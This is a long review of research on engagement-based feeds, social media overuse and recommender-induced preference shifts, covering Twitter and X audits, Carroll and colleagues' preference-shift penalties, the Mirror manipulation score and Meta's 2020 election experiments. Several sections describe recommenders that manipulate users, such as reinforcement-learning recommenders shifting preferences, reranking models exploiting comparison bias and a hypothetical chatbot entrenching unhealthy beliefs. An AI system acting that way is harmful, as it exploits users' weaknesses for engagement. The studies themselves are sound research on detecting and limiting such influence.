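The 31% estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price, so it is less certain than the measured fall of 22 minutes. The participants were volunteers, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys walked people through setting limits that matched their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the limits without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. However, the estimate rises when they reweight the sample to resemble the American population.

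*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) uses the same data to show that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. The payments also improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary). This improvement came mainly from better concentration. Happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

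They estimate the average loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or less than 30 cents per unwanted hour. For the whole United States, that is about $20 billion a year. But they also cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off with it than without it.

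### Twitter's ranking compared with a chronological feed

Allcott and colleagues measured how long people use an app. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied which posts an engagement-based ranking selects. They compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed of the accounts each person followed, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts in any feed. Users might sincerely prefer the angrier posts from those accounts, so the researchers also asked them, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

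In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order. The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

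| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement-based feed also contained more partisan tweets and more hostility between political groups (+0.24 standard deviations each). Its tweets made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (+0.08). Readers also felt a little happier (+0.12).

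Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking to those in the chronological feed. For political tweets, however, they said they wanted the ranking's selections less than the chronological ones. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based feed.

The researchers then built a third feed from the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, using the ten that the person most wanted to see and breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry, sad and anxious than Twitter's engagement-based feed, and happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. The new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either group, compared with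 the engagement-based one.

In another version, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more tweets from their own side. But reducing hostility was then the researchers' goal as well as the users', and a platform that made the same choice would have to defend it.

Both versions drew on only 20 tweets, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. Users might have welcomed civil posts from political opponents if there had been more to choose from. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users. The study captured only one moment, so it can't show how writers would respond to a different ranking.

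A newer audit by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, offers similar evidence. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users of X and compared the values each person said they held, such as caring, tradition or security, with the values expressed in their feed. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from the accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values that the ranking amplified among those posts.

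Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly matched at all, and those Democrats replied to were slightly opposed to their values. People often reply to object. Because X's formula weighted replies far more heavily than likes, arguing with a stranger could bring a user more posts like the stranger's.

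This explanation also fits the finding that the mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), but the study did not test the explanation causally. The data on participants' own engagement came from only 149 people. General values are also an imperfect guide to what people want to read, since someone who cares deeply about nature may still prefer jokes.

### The case for trusting what people do

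Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices, which they call revealed preferences, more than their stated wishes. Opening an app takes time that people could spend on something else, while a survey answer takes almost no effort. People may also tell a researcher what they think they ought to want. Someone who asks for more foreign news and then skips every article about it may have said what sounded respectable, rather than given in to impulse.

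There is good evidence that people use platforms more when content is ranked by engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of academics and staff from seven platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on roughly chronological feeds, and even after months or years those users spent less time on the service and returned less often. In experiments in 2020, such feeds reduced time spent over three months by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

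In the same experiments, chronological feeds also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal rankings' advantage here can't be attributed to engagement alone, because they also contained terms that demoted low-quality material.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are better evidence of welfare than long visits, because the reflective self decides whether to open the app. But users return as long as a visit is worth more than nothing, so in the earlier table, someone whose visits are worth 1 returns as reliably as someone whose visits are worth 5. Retention can therefore show that people prefer a feed to no feed, but not that the feed is close to the best one for them.

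People don't always think before opening an app, either. More than 70% of Allcott and colleagues' participants said they often or always checked their phone as soon as they woke up. Others may stay on a platform because everyone they know is there. Allcott and colleagues cite research that found some users would prefer a platform not to exist but keep using it for fear of missing out.

They propose a more useful distinction, between features that are merely engaging and features that are addictive. Both increase use, but people choosing in advance would allow themselves more of the engaging features and restrict the addictive ones. A company could test this by having people choose today which features will be switched on next week, rather than only asking their opinion.

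### Surveys, quality scores and controls

The most direct remedy is to ask users about particular posts. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used such surveys, asking, for example, whether a post was worth the user's time. Platforms usually show the surveys to a random sample of users, which is an advantage over likes and comments, most of which come from a small minority. A group promoting a post can easily organise likes for it but can't choose to receive the survey, although anyone who does receive one can still answer strategically.

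The main problem is that users answer far too few survey questions, so a platform has to predict the rest of their answers, as YouTube does with its star ratings. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Their accuracy can also differ between subjects, such as cats and politics. Milli and colleagues' alternative feeds used people's actual answers, so a platform relying on predictions would probably achieve a smaller improvement.

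Surveys may be more useful for checking a metric than for replacing it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how they feel after a session. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish, and the company could help people stop sooner. The company should not aim only to minimise regret, because people who never open the app have no regret about using it.

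General questions about satisfaction or well-being are less helpful for testing new features. Workshop participants said that ranking changes seldom change the answers enough to be detected in an ordinary experiment. A company that launches only features that produce a measurable gain will therefore tend to follow engagement, even if it also asks users how satisfied they are.

Companies can also score a post's quality without asking the person who will see it, using paid raters, clickbait predictions, or evidence that the post was copied. These scores often conflict with engagement. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". In 2020 Facebook's staff found that users were less likely to rate the posts with the greatest reach "good for the world" than the average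 post, and more likely to rate them "bad for the world".

Yet using quality scores in ranking can increase user activity in the long run, even if it reduces activity at first. Facebook removed many quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

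Someone still has to decide what counts as quality. A company can reduce its own discretion by favouring posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to only one side. X's Community Notes, which attach corrections to posts, use a similar rule. But this approach favours common ground, which isn't always what a particular reader wants.

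A cheaper approach is to interpret existing data more carefully. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, call it "tolerance" when someone opens a video out of curiosity, realises they don't want it and keeps watching for a while anyway. A recommender normally records this as interest. In two surveys, of 6,644 and 3,864 people, the researchers found that such experiences were common and left people frustrated. In an experiment on a video platform with millions of users, they then stopped treating signs of tolerance as ordinary interest, and the share of users who returned the next day rose by up to 0.67%. This suggests that the old labels had reduced visits as well as wasting people's time.

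Platforms can let users say what they want through controls such as "see less like this", blocking or muting. When people use these controls, their choices agree well with surveys and quality scores. But few people use them, and those who do are not typical users. Groups can also abuse the controls, for instance by reporting an opponent's posts to make them less visible.

Most phones offer time limits, but Allcott and colleagues say that people rarely use them, partly because they are buried in settings menus. Most built-in limits also let users continue immediately, when temptation is strongest. In the researchers' experiment, some participants instead had to wait 2, 5 or 20 minutes before extending a limit. A delay gives the impulse time to pass but still lets people continue if they need to.

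### What it costs users to steer an algorithm

Even without special controls, people can try to train a feed by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* examines how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile. In its model, a user's reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, and their impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm learns from what people accept and recommends whatever is predicted to bring the most engagement.

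Suppose someone wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Accepting the singer leads to ten songs on average, and accepting calm music leads to four. If the listener always accepts both, the algorithm will keep recommending the singer. Calm music becomes the more engaging choice only if the listener accepts the singer less than 40% of the time, because 0.4 × 10 = 4.

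Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. This is worthwhile only if the listener looks far enough ahead, beyond a critical horizon. With a shorter horizon, the listener does better by accepting the singer, and ends up adapting to the algorithm. Getting better recommendations can be harder when most listeners do want the singer, because the algorithm starts from that assumption and anyone who wants something else has to do more to show it.

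Because this critical horizon can be long, the paper considers adding a button that takes a little effort to press and brings no direct benefit. The listener can press it to show they don't want more of the singer, without turning off the current song. The effort makes the signal informative, since people would not bother unless they meant it. In the model, requiring even a little effort greatly shortens the horizon users need.

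This result assumes that the algorithm correctly infers what each signal means and responds to it, and that listeners plan their behaviour accordingly. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people struggled to get the recommendations they wanted even with controls. The button would also do nothing for people who never pressed it, and the platforms' experience with existing controls suggests that most people would never press it.

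## Predicting and limiting changes in users' preferences, 2021 to 2026

A button for refusing recommendations helps people who know what they want, but long use of a feed may change what they want. A platform could try to forecast such changes before it launches a new recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to forecast the changes, judge whether they are worrying, and train a recommender to avoid those that are.

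The researchers who built the simulated news site and political feed wrote their own rules for how users' preferences change. This method instead learns the rules from records of what users saw and chose, so a platform could in principle apply it to its own logs.

### Inferring preferences from choices

The method describes a user's preferences as a list of numbers, u, and each item as a list of the same length, x. The value of an item to the user is the product of the two:

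value = uᵀx = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + …

Suppose the first number stands for politics and the second for cooking. Someone with preferences (0.2, 0.9) values a political video, (1, 0), at 0.2 and a cooking video, (0, 1), at 0.9.

A platform can't observe u, only the slates it showed and what people chose, so it has to assume how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that the probability of choosing an item is proportional to exp(β uᵀx), after allowing for how common that kind of item is on the slate. β measures how reliably people choose what they value. Offered one video of each kind, the person above picks cooking 67% of the time if β is 1 and 94% if β is 4.

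A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices and estimates the user's preferences at the next step. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of what the user will pick from the next slate, and training adjusts the network to make the prediction match the actual choice. To predict well, the network has to learn how preferences change in response to what users see.

The platform can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet:

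1. The network estimates the user's preferences from their history.
2. The new recommender produces a slate.
3. The program draws a choice from the probabilities that the choice rule gives.
4. It adds the slate and the choice to the history and returns to the first step.

Averaging many such simulated futures gives a forecast of the user's preferences. Existing users' preferences may already have changed under the old recommender, so another network uses their later behaviour to estimate their initial preferences. The platform can then estimate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender from the start.

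The forecasts depend heavily on the choice rule, because the same clicks could come from strong preferences that people act on erratically or from weak ones that they act on reliably. In tests on simulated users, the network's estimates were nearly as good as an exact calculation that used the true rules of preference change, even when the assumed choice rule was somewhat wrong. A wrong rule also made the network worse at predicting choices, and a platform could check those predictions. But the rule treats whatever people reliably pick as what they value, so the party guest's weakness for potato chips would count as a preference for chips.

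### Comparing a change with a "safe" one

A forecast that users will change doesn't tell a platform whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes. They choose a reference path that they consider fairly safe, and flag any recommender that takes users far from it. Their measure of the distance is

D = Σ E[xₜᵀuₜ − xₜᵀuₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

Here xₜ is the item the user chooses at step t under the new recommender, uₜ is their preferences at that step, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ is the preferences they would have had on the safe path. D therefore measures how much more users value the items they chose than they would have valued them on the safe path. A user whose tastes change a great deal adds little to D if they would have valued those items about as much on the safe path.

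The simplest safe path is no change at all, which means evaluating everything by the user's initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, since people change anyway. Their other safe path is "natural" shifts, ideally the changes that someone would undergo if they could see all the available content and choose freely from it. Since no such person exists, they use the preferences that people would develop under a recommender that picks content at random.

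We can apply the initial-preference baseline to the earlier two-state user, taking the probability of a click as the value of an item. The sensational feed was worth 6.57 in clicks but only 4 to the original broad user, as under the path-specific objective, so D is 2.57. D is zero for the quality feed, so the baseline correctly flags the sensational one.

If the platform adds the broad user's valuation to actual clicks with equal weight, it still shows the sensational feed, which scores 6.57 + 4 = 10.57 against 5 + 5 = 10 for the quality feed. To reverse the order, the platform must give the broad user's valuation more than 1.57 times the weight of clicks.

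The "natural" baseline does worse here. Suppose half of the items in a random feed are sensational, and a narrow user clicks quality items 30% of the time. The random feed then makes a tenth of the remaining broad users narrow at every step. The sensational feed is worth 5.89 and the quality feed 4.05 when judged by the preferences that users develop under the random feed, so this baseline favours the sensational feed, which it was meant to detect. If only one random item in ten were sensational, the two feeds would be worth nearly the same, with the sensational feed at 4.61 and the quality feed at 4.69.

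A random feed is therefore only as neutral as the catalogue it draws from, which creators may have filled with whatever the previous ranking rewarded. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), which models how opinions drift in social networks, also cites evidence that people tend to follow even random recommendations closely.

### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues had to test the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences. The simulated users followed a model adapted from Bernheim and colleagues' 2021 economic theory, in which people drift towards preferences they expect to be easy to satisfy. A direction on a circle represented each user's preferences, and everyone started near 130°. Users chose more predictably when their preferences were around 80°, and much more predictably around 270°, so a recommender could gain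 engagement by shifting their preferences towards those angles. The network learned from 7,500 histories of ten choices each.

To penalise unwanted shifts, the researchers trained some recommenders to maximise an equally weighted sum of three valuations of the chosen items, based on the user's current, initial and "natural" preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences | Sum |
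|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but it scored 35% worse than the myopic recommender on the sum. It concentrated users' preferences in one region far from where they began, and the items users ended up choosing would have had no value to them under their original preferences. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less far, and scored 40% worse than penalised reinforcement learning.

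The last comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was the only long-horizon one that Carroll and colleagues trained to maximise the sum they used for scoring. The loss of engagement is more informative. They call it slight, but 5.28 is 30% below 7.49, and YouTube's engineers had reported changes in watch time of less than 1% as worthwhile. The penalised myopic recommender is more attractive, since it beat the ordinary myopic one on both engagement and the sum, but Carroll and colleagues consider its behaviour somewhat arbitrary because it optimises the three valuations only one step at a time.

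These results used the true rules of preference change, which no platform has, so the researchers also trained and scored recommenders with the learned network. The penalised recommender still scored higher than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the network estimated its score accurately, at 15.15 against a true 15.52. But the network's estimate for ordinary reinforcement learning was 7.17, more than double the true score of 3.36. The largest overestimate was therefore for the recommender whose problems were most important to detect, perhaps because it shifted users' preferences in ways that the training histories hardly covered.

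The researchers also designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would benefit from shifting users' preferences. The experiment therefore tests whether their method can detect and reduce a shift, but does not show how often real recommenders cause one.

### Measuring manipulation in a recommender's gains

A new recommender may get more clicks from people because it predicts what they want better or because it exploits their weaknesses better. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish these two causes with a simulation framework called Mirror.

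Mirror first shows each simulated user every item alone, before any recommendations. The probability of a click at this stage is the user's initial preference for the item, and the highest-scoring items are the user's favourites. A recommender then serves the same users. If they click more overall but a smaller share of their clicks goes to favourites, Zhu and colleagues count the gain as manipulation. Their score for a ranked list is

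ManiScore = exp(max[(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0] + max[(C − C₀)/(C + C₀), 0])

C is the click rate and F is the share of clicks that go to favourites. C₀ and F₀ are the same quantities when the list follows the user's initial preferences. The score ranges from 1 (no manipulation) to e² (about 7.4).

Zhu and colleagues tested several algorithms in four simulated settings. Better click rates generally came with more manipulation. The worst results in single lists came from reranking models, which account for how items on a page affect one another. These had learned to use comparison bias, which makes people more likely to choose an item after seeing a similar but worse one. In sequences of recommendations, models that used people's recent behaviour changed preferences more than models that did not.

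The researchers also varied the training data, mixing histories from a strategy that followed users' initial preferences with histories from one that only maximised clicks. Algorithms became more manipulative as the share of click-maximising histories grew, and more powerful models were more sensitive to the mix. A platform that trains each recommender on its predecessor's logs could therefore pass manipulation on without noticing.

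The comparison-bias result is persuasive because a worse alternative on the page gives people no new reason to want the item beside it. The ManiScore is harder to trust. If a recommender raises the click rate from 20% to 30% while the share of clicks on favourites falls from 60% to 40%, the score is exp(0.2 + 0.2), or about 1.49. Yet people still click favourites on 12% of the items shown, as before, and all the extra clicks go to items they did not originally favour. They might have been tricked or might have discovered something new. Even if the share going to favourites had stayed at 60%, the rise in clicks alone would have given a score of 1.22.

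Zhu and colleagues deliberately simplify manipulation, defining it as any change in users' preferences during use that also increases the platform's revenue, whatever anyone intended. This includes cases where a music service introduces someone to jazz and they gratefully keep subscribing as a result.

A measure of change can also miss cases where people are harmed by staying the same. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) examines Amazon's book recommendations using Barrier-to-Exit, a measure of how difficult a recommender makes it for users to change their preferences. A company might profit from a high barrier because customers with stable preferences are easier to predict. Unlike Mirror, the study concerns a commercial system, but its data are only a biased fraction of what the recommender uses.

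### Eight notions of alignment

All these measures need a standard for judging a change. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues examined whether any general standard works. They extended the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning problem. The usual model has a single reward function.

A dynamic-reward Markov decision process adds the person's cognitive state, θ, to a standard Markov decision process. θ covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects the person's judgement. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. A person can therefore give the same action opposite ratings before and after their θ changes. If no policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, the mathematics does not determine what the system should do, and somebody has to choose which θ's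 reward function to use in evaluating each step.

The paper compares eight ways of choosing, using several small examples. One is the earlier case of Bob and the conspiracy theories. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the greatest ambition of a man named Derek is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. He doesn't pursue it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. A third concerns clickbait, which pleases users at first and then leaves them disillusioned. In a fourth, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once energised she is glad of the nudges.

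The table shows what the best policy does under seven of the notions, assuming Bob starts out opposed to conspiracy theories and Diana starts out tired. The clickbait column assumes a horizon of at most two steps.

| Notion | Convert Bob? | Push Derek into poetry? | Serve clickbait? | Nudge Diana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Yes | No | Only at the last step | Yes |
| Final reward | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
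| Initial reward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts reward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Myopic reward | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time reward | No | No | No | No |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No | No |

**Real-time reward** scores each step by the preferences the person has at that moment. Reinforcement-learning recommenders come closest to this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at the time. A system that optimises this reward converts Bob, as in the earlier example.

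**Final reward** scores every step by the user's final preferences, including steps the user hated at the time. This has some appeal, since people often understand an experience better afterwards. But it leaves the system free to change users so that they approve of what it did. It would convert Bob even over a single step.

**Initial reward** judges every outcome by the user's starting preferences, like the first baseline in the 2022 method. This protects Bob if he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories. If he already believes them, the optimal policy is to keep him believing them, and to win him back if he ever changes his mind. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences could similarly encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Asking people for their preferences again from time to time may not help, because someone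 whose preferences the system has kept from changing may give the same answer.

Optimising for a person's initial reward also leaves the system with an incentive to influence them. Derek initially wants to write poetry, so the system pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he rates every step at −10 once he is a poet.

**Natural shifts reward** evaluates outcomes by the preferences a person would have developed without the system, which is the idea behind the random-recommender baseline. It allows for ordinary growth but does not reward the system for helping someone grow in a better direction. An assistant optimising it would also push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept wanting to be a poet without the assistant.

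**Myopic reward** counts only the next step and the user's current self, so a system that maximises it serves clickbait to anyone who is not yet disillusioned. Lengthening the horizon would fix this but could create other incentives. In one constructed example, influencing the user is impossible with a horizon of 1 step, suboptimal with 2 to 5, optimal with 6 to 15, and suboptimal again from 16. Engineers therefore can't assume that either lengthening or shortening the horizon is safe.

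**Constrained real-time reward** has the system serve the person's preferences at each moment, using only policies that let their cognitive state develop exactly as it would have without the system. This rules out all influence on that state, including the kind a good teacher or therapist would have.

Privileged reward, which the table omits, relies on one version of the user that the designers have declared correct. Its results depend entirely on whether they chose well.

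**ParetoUD** is the paper's own proposal, and it permits influence only if nobody loses. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

E[Σ R_θ under the policy] ≥ E[Σ R_θ under inaction], for every θ

From these policies, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for any self without becoming worse for another. It leaves Bob and Derek alone, as most people would want, but it also leaves Diana on the couch because her tired self objects.

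*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. Inaction always passes the test in the formula, but ParetoUD chooses another policy whenever all the possible selves accept it and at least one prefers it. How often that happens on a real platform is an open question. A feed serves items on thousands of subjects, and one possible self with a strong objection is enough to rule out a policy.

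ParetoUD also depends on what counts as doing nothing. If a platform counts keeping its current feed as doing nothing, the rule protects that feed. For the two-state user, the broad self will veto a change from the quality feed to the sensational one, and the narrow self will veto the reverse change.

### A budget for influence

The 2022 method penalises unwanted shifts in users' preferences, but a recommender can still cause them if the extra engagement outweighs the penalty. Kanwal and Tran propose a fixed limit that applies however much engagement the recommender could gain by exceeding it. Their example is a feed that optimises for immediate enjoyment and serves ever faster, more stimulating content until users can no longer concentrate on anything long.

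They compare the user's expected preferences under the system's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀:

gapₜ = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

where d is some measure of distance. An acceptable policy must satisfy two conditions:

Σ gapₜ ≤ B  and  gapₜ ≤ δₘₐₓ at every step

B is a budget for total influence over the whole period, and δₘₐₓ is a cap on influence at each step, which Kanwal and Tran intend as a limit on how fast people change. The baseline can vary with the setting, and for an educational program they suggest a human tutor, so that the program may change a pupil about as much as a tutor would. This avoids the main problem with constrained real-time reward, which is that it forbids teaching altogether.

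The two-state user shows how the limits would work. Let θ be the probability that the user has turned narrow, and let the baseline be the quality feed, which leaves θ at zero. One sensational item creates a gap of 0.2 from the baseline, two create a gap of 0.36, and three a gap of 0.488. If δₘₐₓ is 0.4, the feed can show at most two sensational items.

As written, this cap limits how far the user's preferences have moved at any moment, but not how fast they move, so a system could use the whole allowance in one step. To limit speed, the cap would have to restrict how much that distance changes from one step to the next.

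The budget has its own loophole, because a system with a fixed horizon could use less of it by delaying its influence until the end. Suppose the platform measures the gap after each of ten items. A sensational item shown first leaves a gap of 0.2 at all ten measurements and uses 2 units of the budget. The same item shown last uses only 0.2 units, although it is just as likely to change the user permanently.

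An average can also hide changes in preferences. If θ is a position on a political scale and a feed is equally likely to push someone left or right, the expected position doesn't change and the gap is zero. Kanwal and Tran mention other ways of representing preferences, some of which would detect these changes. They don't specify which to use, or the distance measure, the baseline and the values of B and δₘₐₓ. They also note that a platform must infer preferences because it can't observe them directly, so errors in a forecast like the one in the 2022 method would also affect the limit.

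### Which self should judge?

The columns for Bob and Diana in the table are identical because Carroll and colleagues gave the two examples the same states, actions, transitions and rewards. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and energised Diana rates it at +100, the same ratings the two Bobs give conspiracy theories. Any rule that uses only this information must therefore either convert Bob to conspiracy theories or leave Diana without a nudge.

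Real education often has the same structure. A pupil who finds poetry dull may resent the lessons, then come to love poetry and be grateful for them. In a learning app's records, this would look like early reluctance followed by heavy, enthusiastic use, and the records of someone drawn into conspiracy videos could look the same. More data of this kind would make the forecasts more accurate, but it would not show which of the two users had been educated.

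Carroll and colleagues accept in principle that the examples are incomplete, because the reward function should already include everything that matters, such as whether the videos are true. But they doubt that designers could ever elicit all of it. In practice, methods for learning rewards pick up temptation, moods and mistaken beliefs along with considered preferences.

Adding up the ratings of different selves doesn't settle the matter either, because it assumes that −100 from one self is exactly as bad as +100 from another is good. The original Bob could defend himself by raising his objection to −10,000, the converted Bob could reply with +20,000, and they could continue with no obvious stopping point.

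Philosophers have tried to avoid the problem by appealing to an idealised self, such as Roderick Firth's omniscient ideal observer. This may be a good account of what it means for a change to be an improvement, but a company cannot find out what omniscient versions of its users would want.

When people distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, they probably rely on facts about how the change happened. Three of these facts seem especially useful, and a platform could collect evidence on each.

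The first criterion is truth. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate when those beliefs affect what they want. This would rule out a conspiracy feed but not a fitness trainer. It doesn't help with matters of taste or morality, and it wouldn't stop a feed from narrowing someone's interests using only true stories.

Another is consent given in advance. Diana may have installed the trainer because she wanted something to push her when she was tired, whereas few people open a video app to change their politics. But advance consent can conflict with the user's later autonomy. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to ignore that instruction. Her first request may reflect her considered judgement, or she may have had good reason to change her mind.

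The last is the user's endorsement of the change afterwards, which Kanwal and Tran also require. On its own, this has the same flaw as final reward, because the converted Bob would endorse his conversion. Endorsement is better evidence when the user knows how the system influenced them and has spent some time away from the system.

These measures are more useful as warnings than as targets, because none of them provides a formula that a recommender could safely maximise. A company that rewarded its system for obtaining users' consent or endorsement would create another proxy for the system to exploit. Carroll and colleagues intended their 2022 method partly as a warning, so that large departures from safe shifts would prompt further investigation. A platform could then ask the affected users what they had wanted, what they knew and whether they welcome the result.

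How cautious a system should be about changing its users depends on why they use it. Someone who signs up for a language course or a therapy program has asked to be changed, and a rule as strict as ParetoUD would deprive them of the benefit. The case for keeping the system's influence close to zero is much stronger for someone who opens a feed to pass ten minutes, because they haven't asked to be changed.

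## Whether real feeds change people: experiments from 2023 to 2026

The users in these simulations changed because researchers programmed them to. Experiments on real people test whether a feed changes anyone at all. Ranking might affect what people see, what they do on the platform, or what they want and believe when they are away from it. If a video app recommends more football, users will see more of it and probably watch more, but they may like it no better than before. Their tastes are more likely to have changed if they look for football elsewhere, or choose it more often than a control group when both groups see the same list of videos.

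### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Academics and Meta researchers ran several experiments on American users around the 2020 presidential election. The best known, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), gave some Facebook and Instagram users a reverse chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December, while a control group kept the normal ranking.

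On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) adds that people saw almost half as much uncivil content. Posts from sources that shared the user's politics made up 48.1% of the chronological feed, compared with 53.7% of the ranked one. Posts from sources on the other side made up 18.7%, compared with 20.7%.

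People also spent less time on both platforms and liked, shared and commented less. They moved some of their time to other apps, spending about two more hours on TikTok and five and a half more on YouTube over the whole study.

Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' political knowledge, how far apart they were on policy, or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The samples were large enough to detect a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

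Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo chamber idea more directly. In a study of 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months, they demoted all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics, reducing such posts to 36.2% of the treated group's feed. None of eight measures of political attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

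The treatment was milder than it sounds, because political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news 6.7%. Most of the posts that replaced the demoted ones came from sources with no clear political leaning, so people did not see many more opposing views.

Another of the experiments removed all reshared posts from people's feeds and also found no significant effect on polarisation. However, the volunteers were not typical users. Only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the control group in the reshare experiment spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average monthly user. The researchers weighted their main estimates to correct for measured differences such as ideology and number of friends, but could not correct for unmeasured ones.

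Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say on the analysis. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the studies rigorous but wrote that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

### The dispute over timing

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed while the experiments were running, to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. These changes altered the normal ranking that the control group saw, but Guess and colleagues had not reported them.

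Bagchi and colleagues used separate data on views of news links and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets fell by around 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, applied throughout the experiment and affected only the ranked feed, then without them the ranked feed would have had only about 22% less (0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This estimate is rough at best, since the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods don't match exactly.

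According to Beckwith (2024), in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*, Guess and colleagues replied that the changes limit how far their results apply to other versions of the algorithm but do not invalidate them. That seems right. The experiment was a fair comparison with the feed Facebook had at the time. But that feed was unusually cautious, so the lack of an effect on attitudes is weaker evidence about the ranking people had in an ordinary month.

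### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off, because switching it off may not undo its earlier effects on users. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. They did not need X's cooperation, because X already let users choose between the two. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed.

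The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. Effects are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
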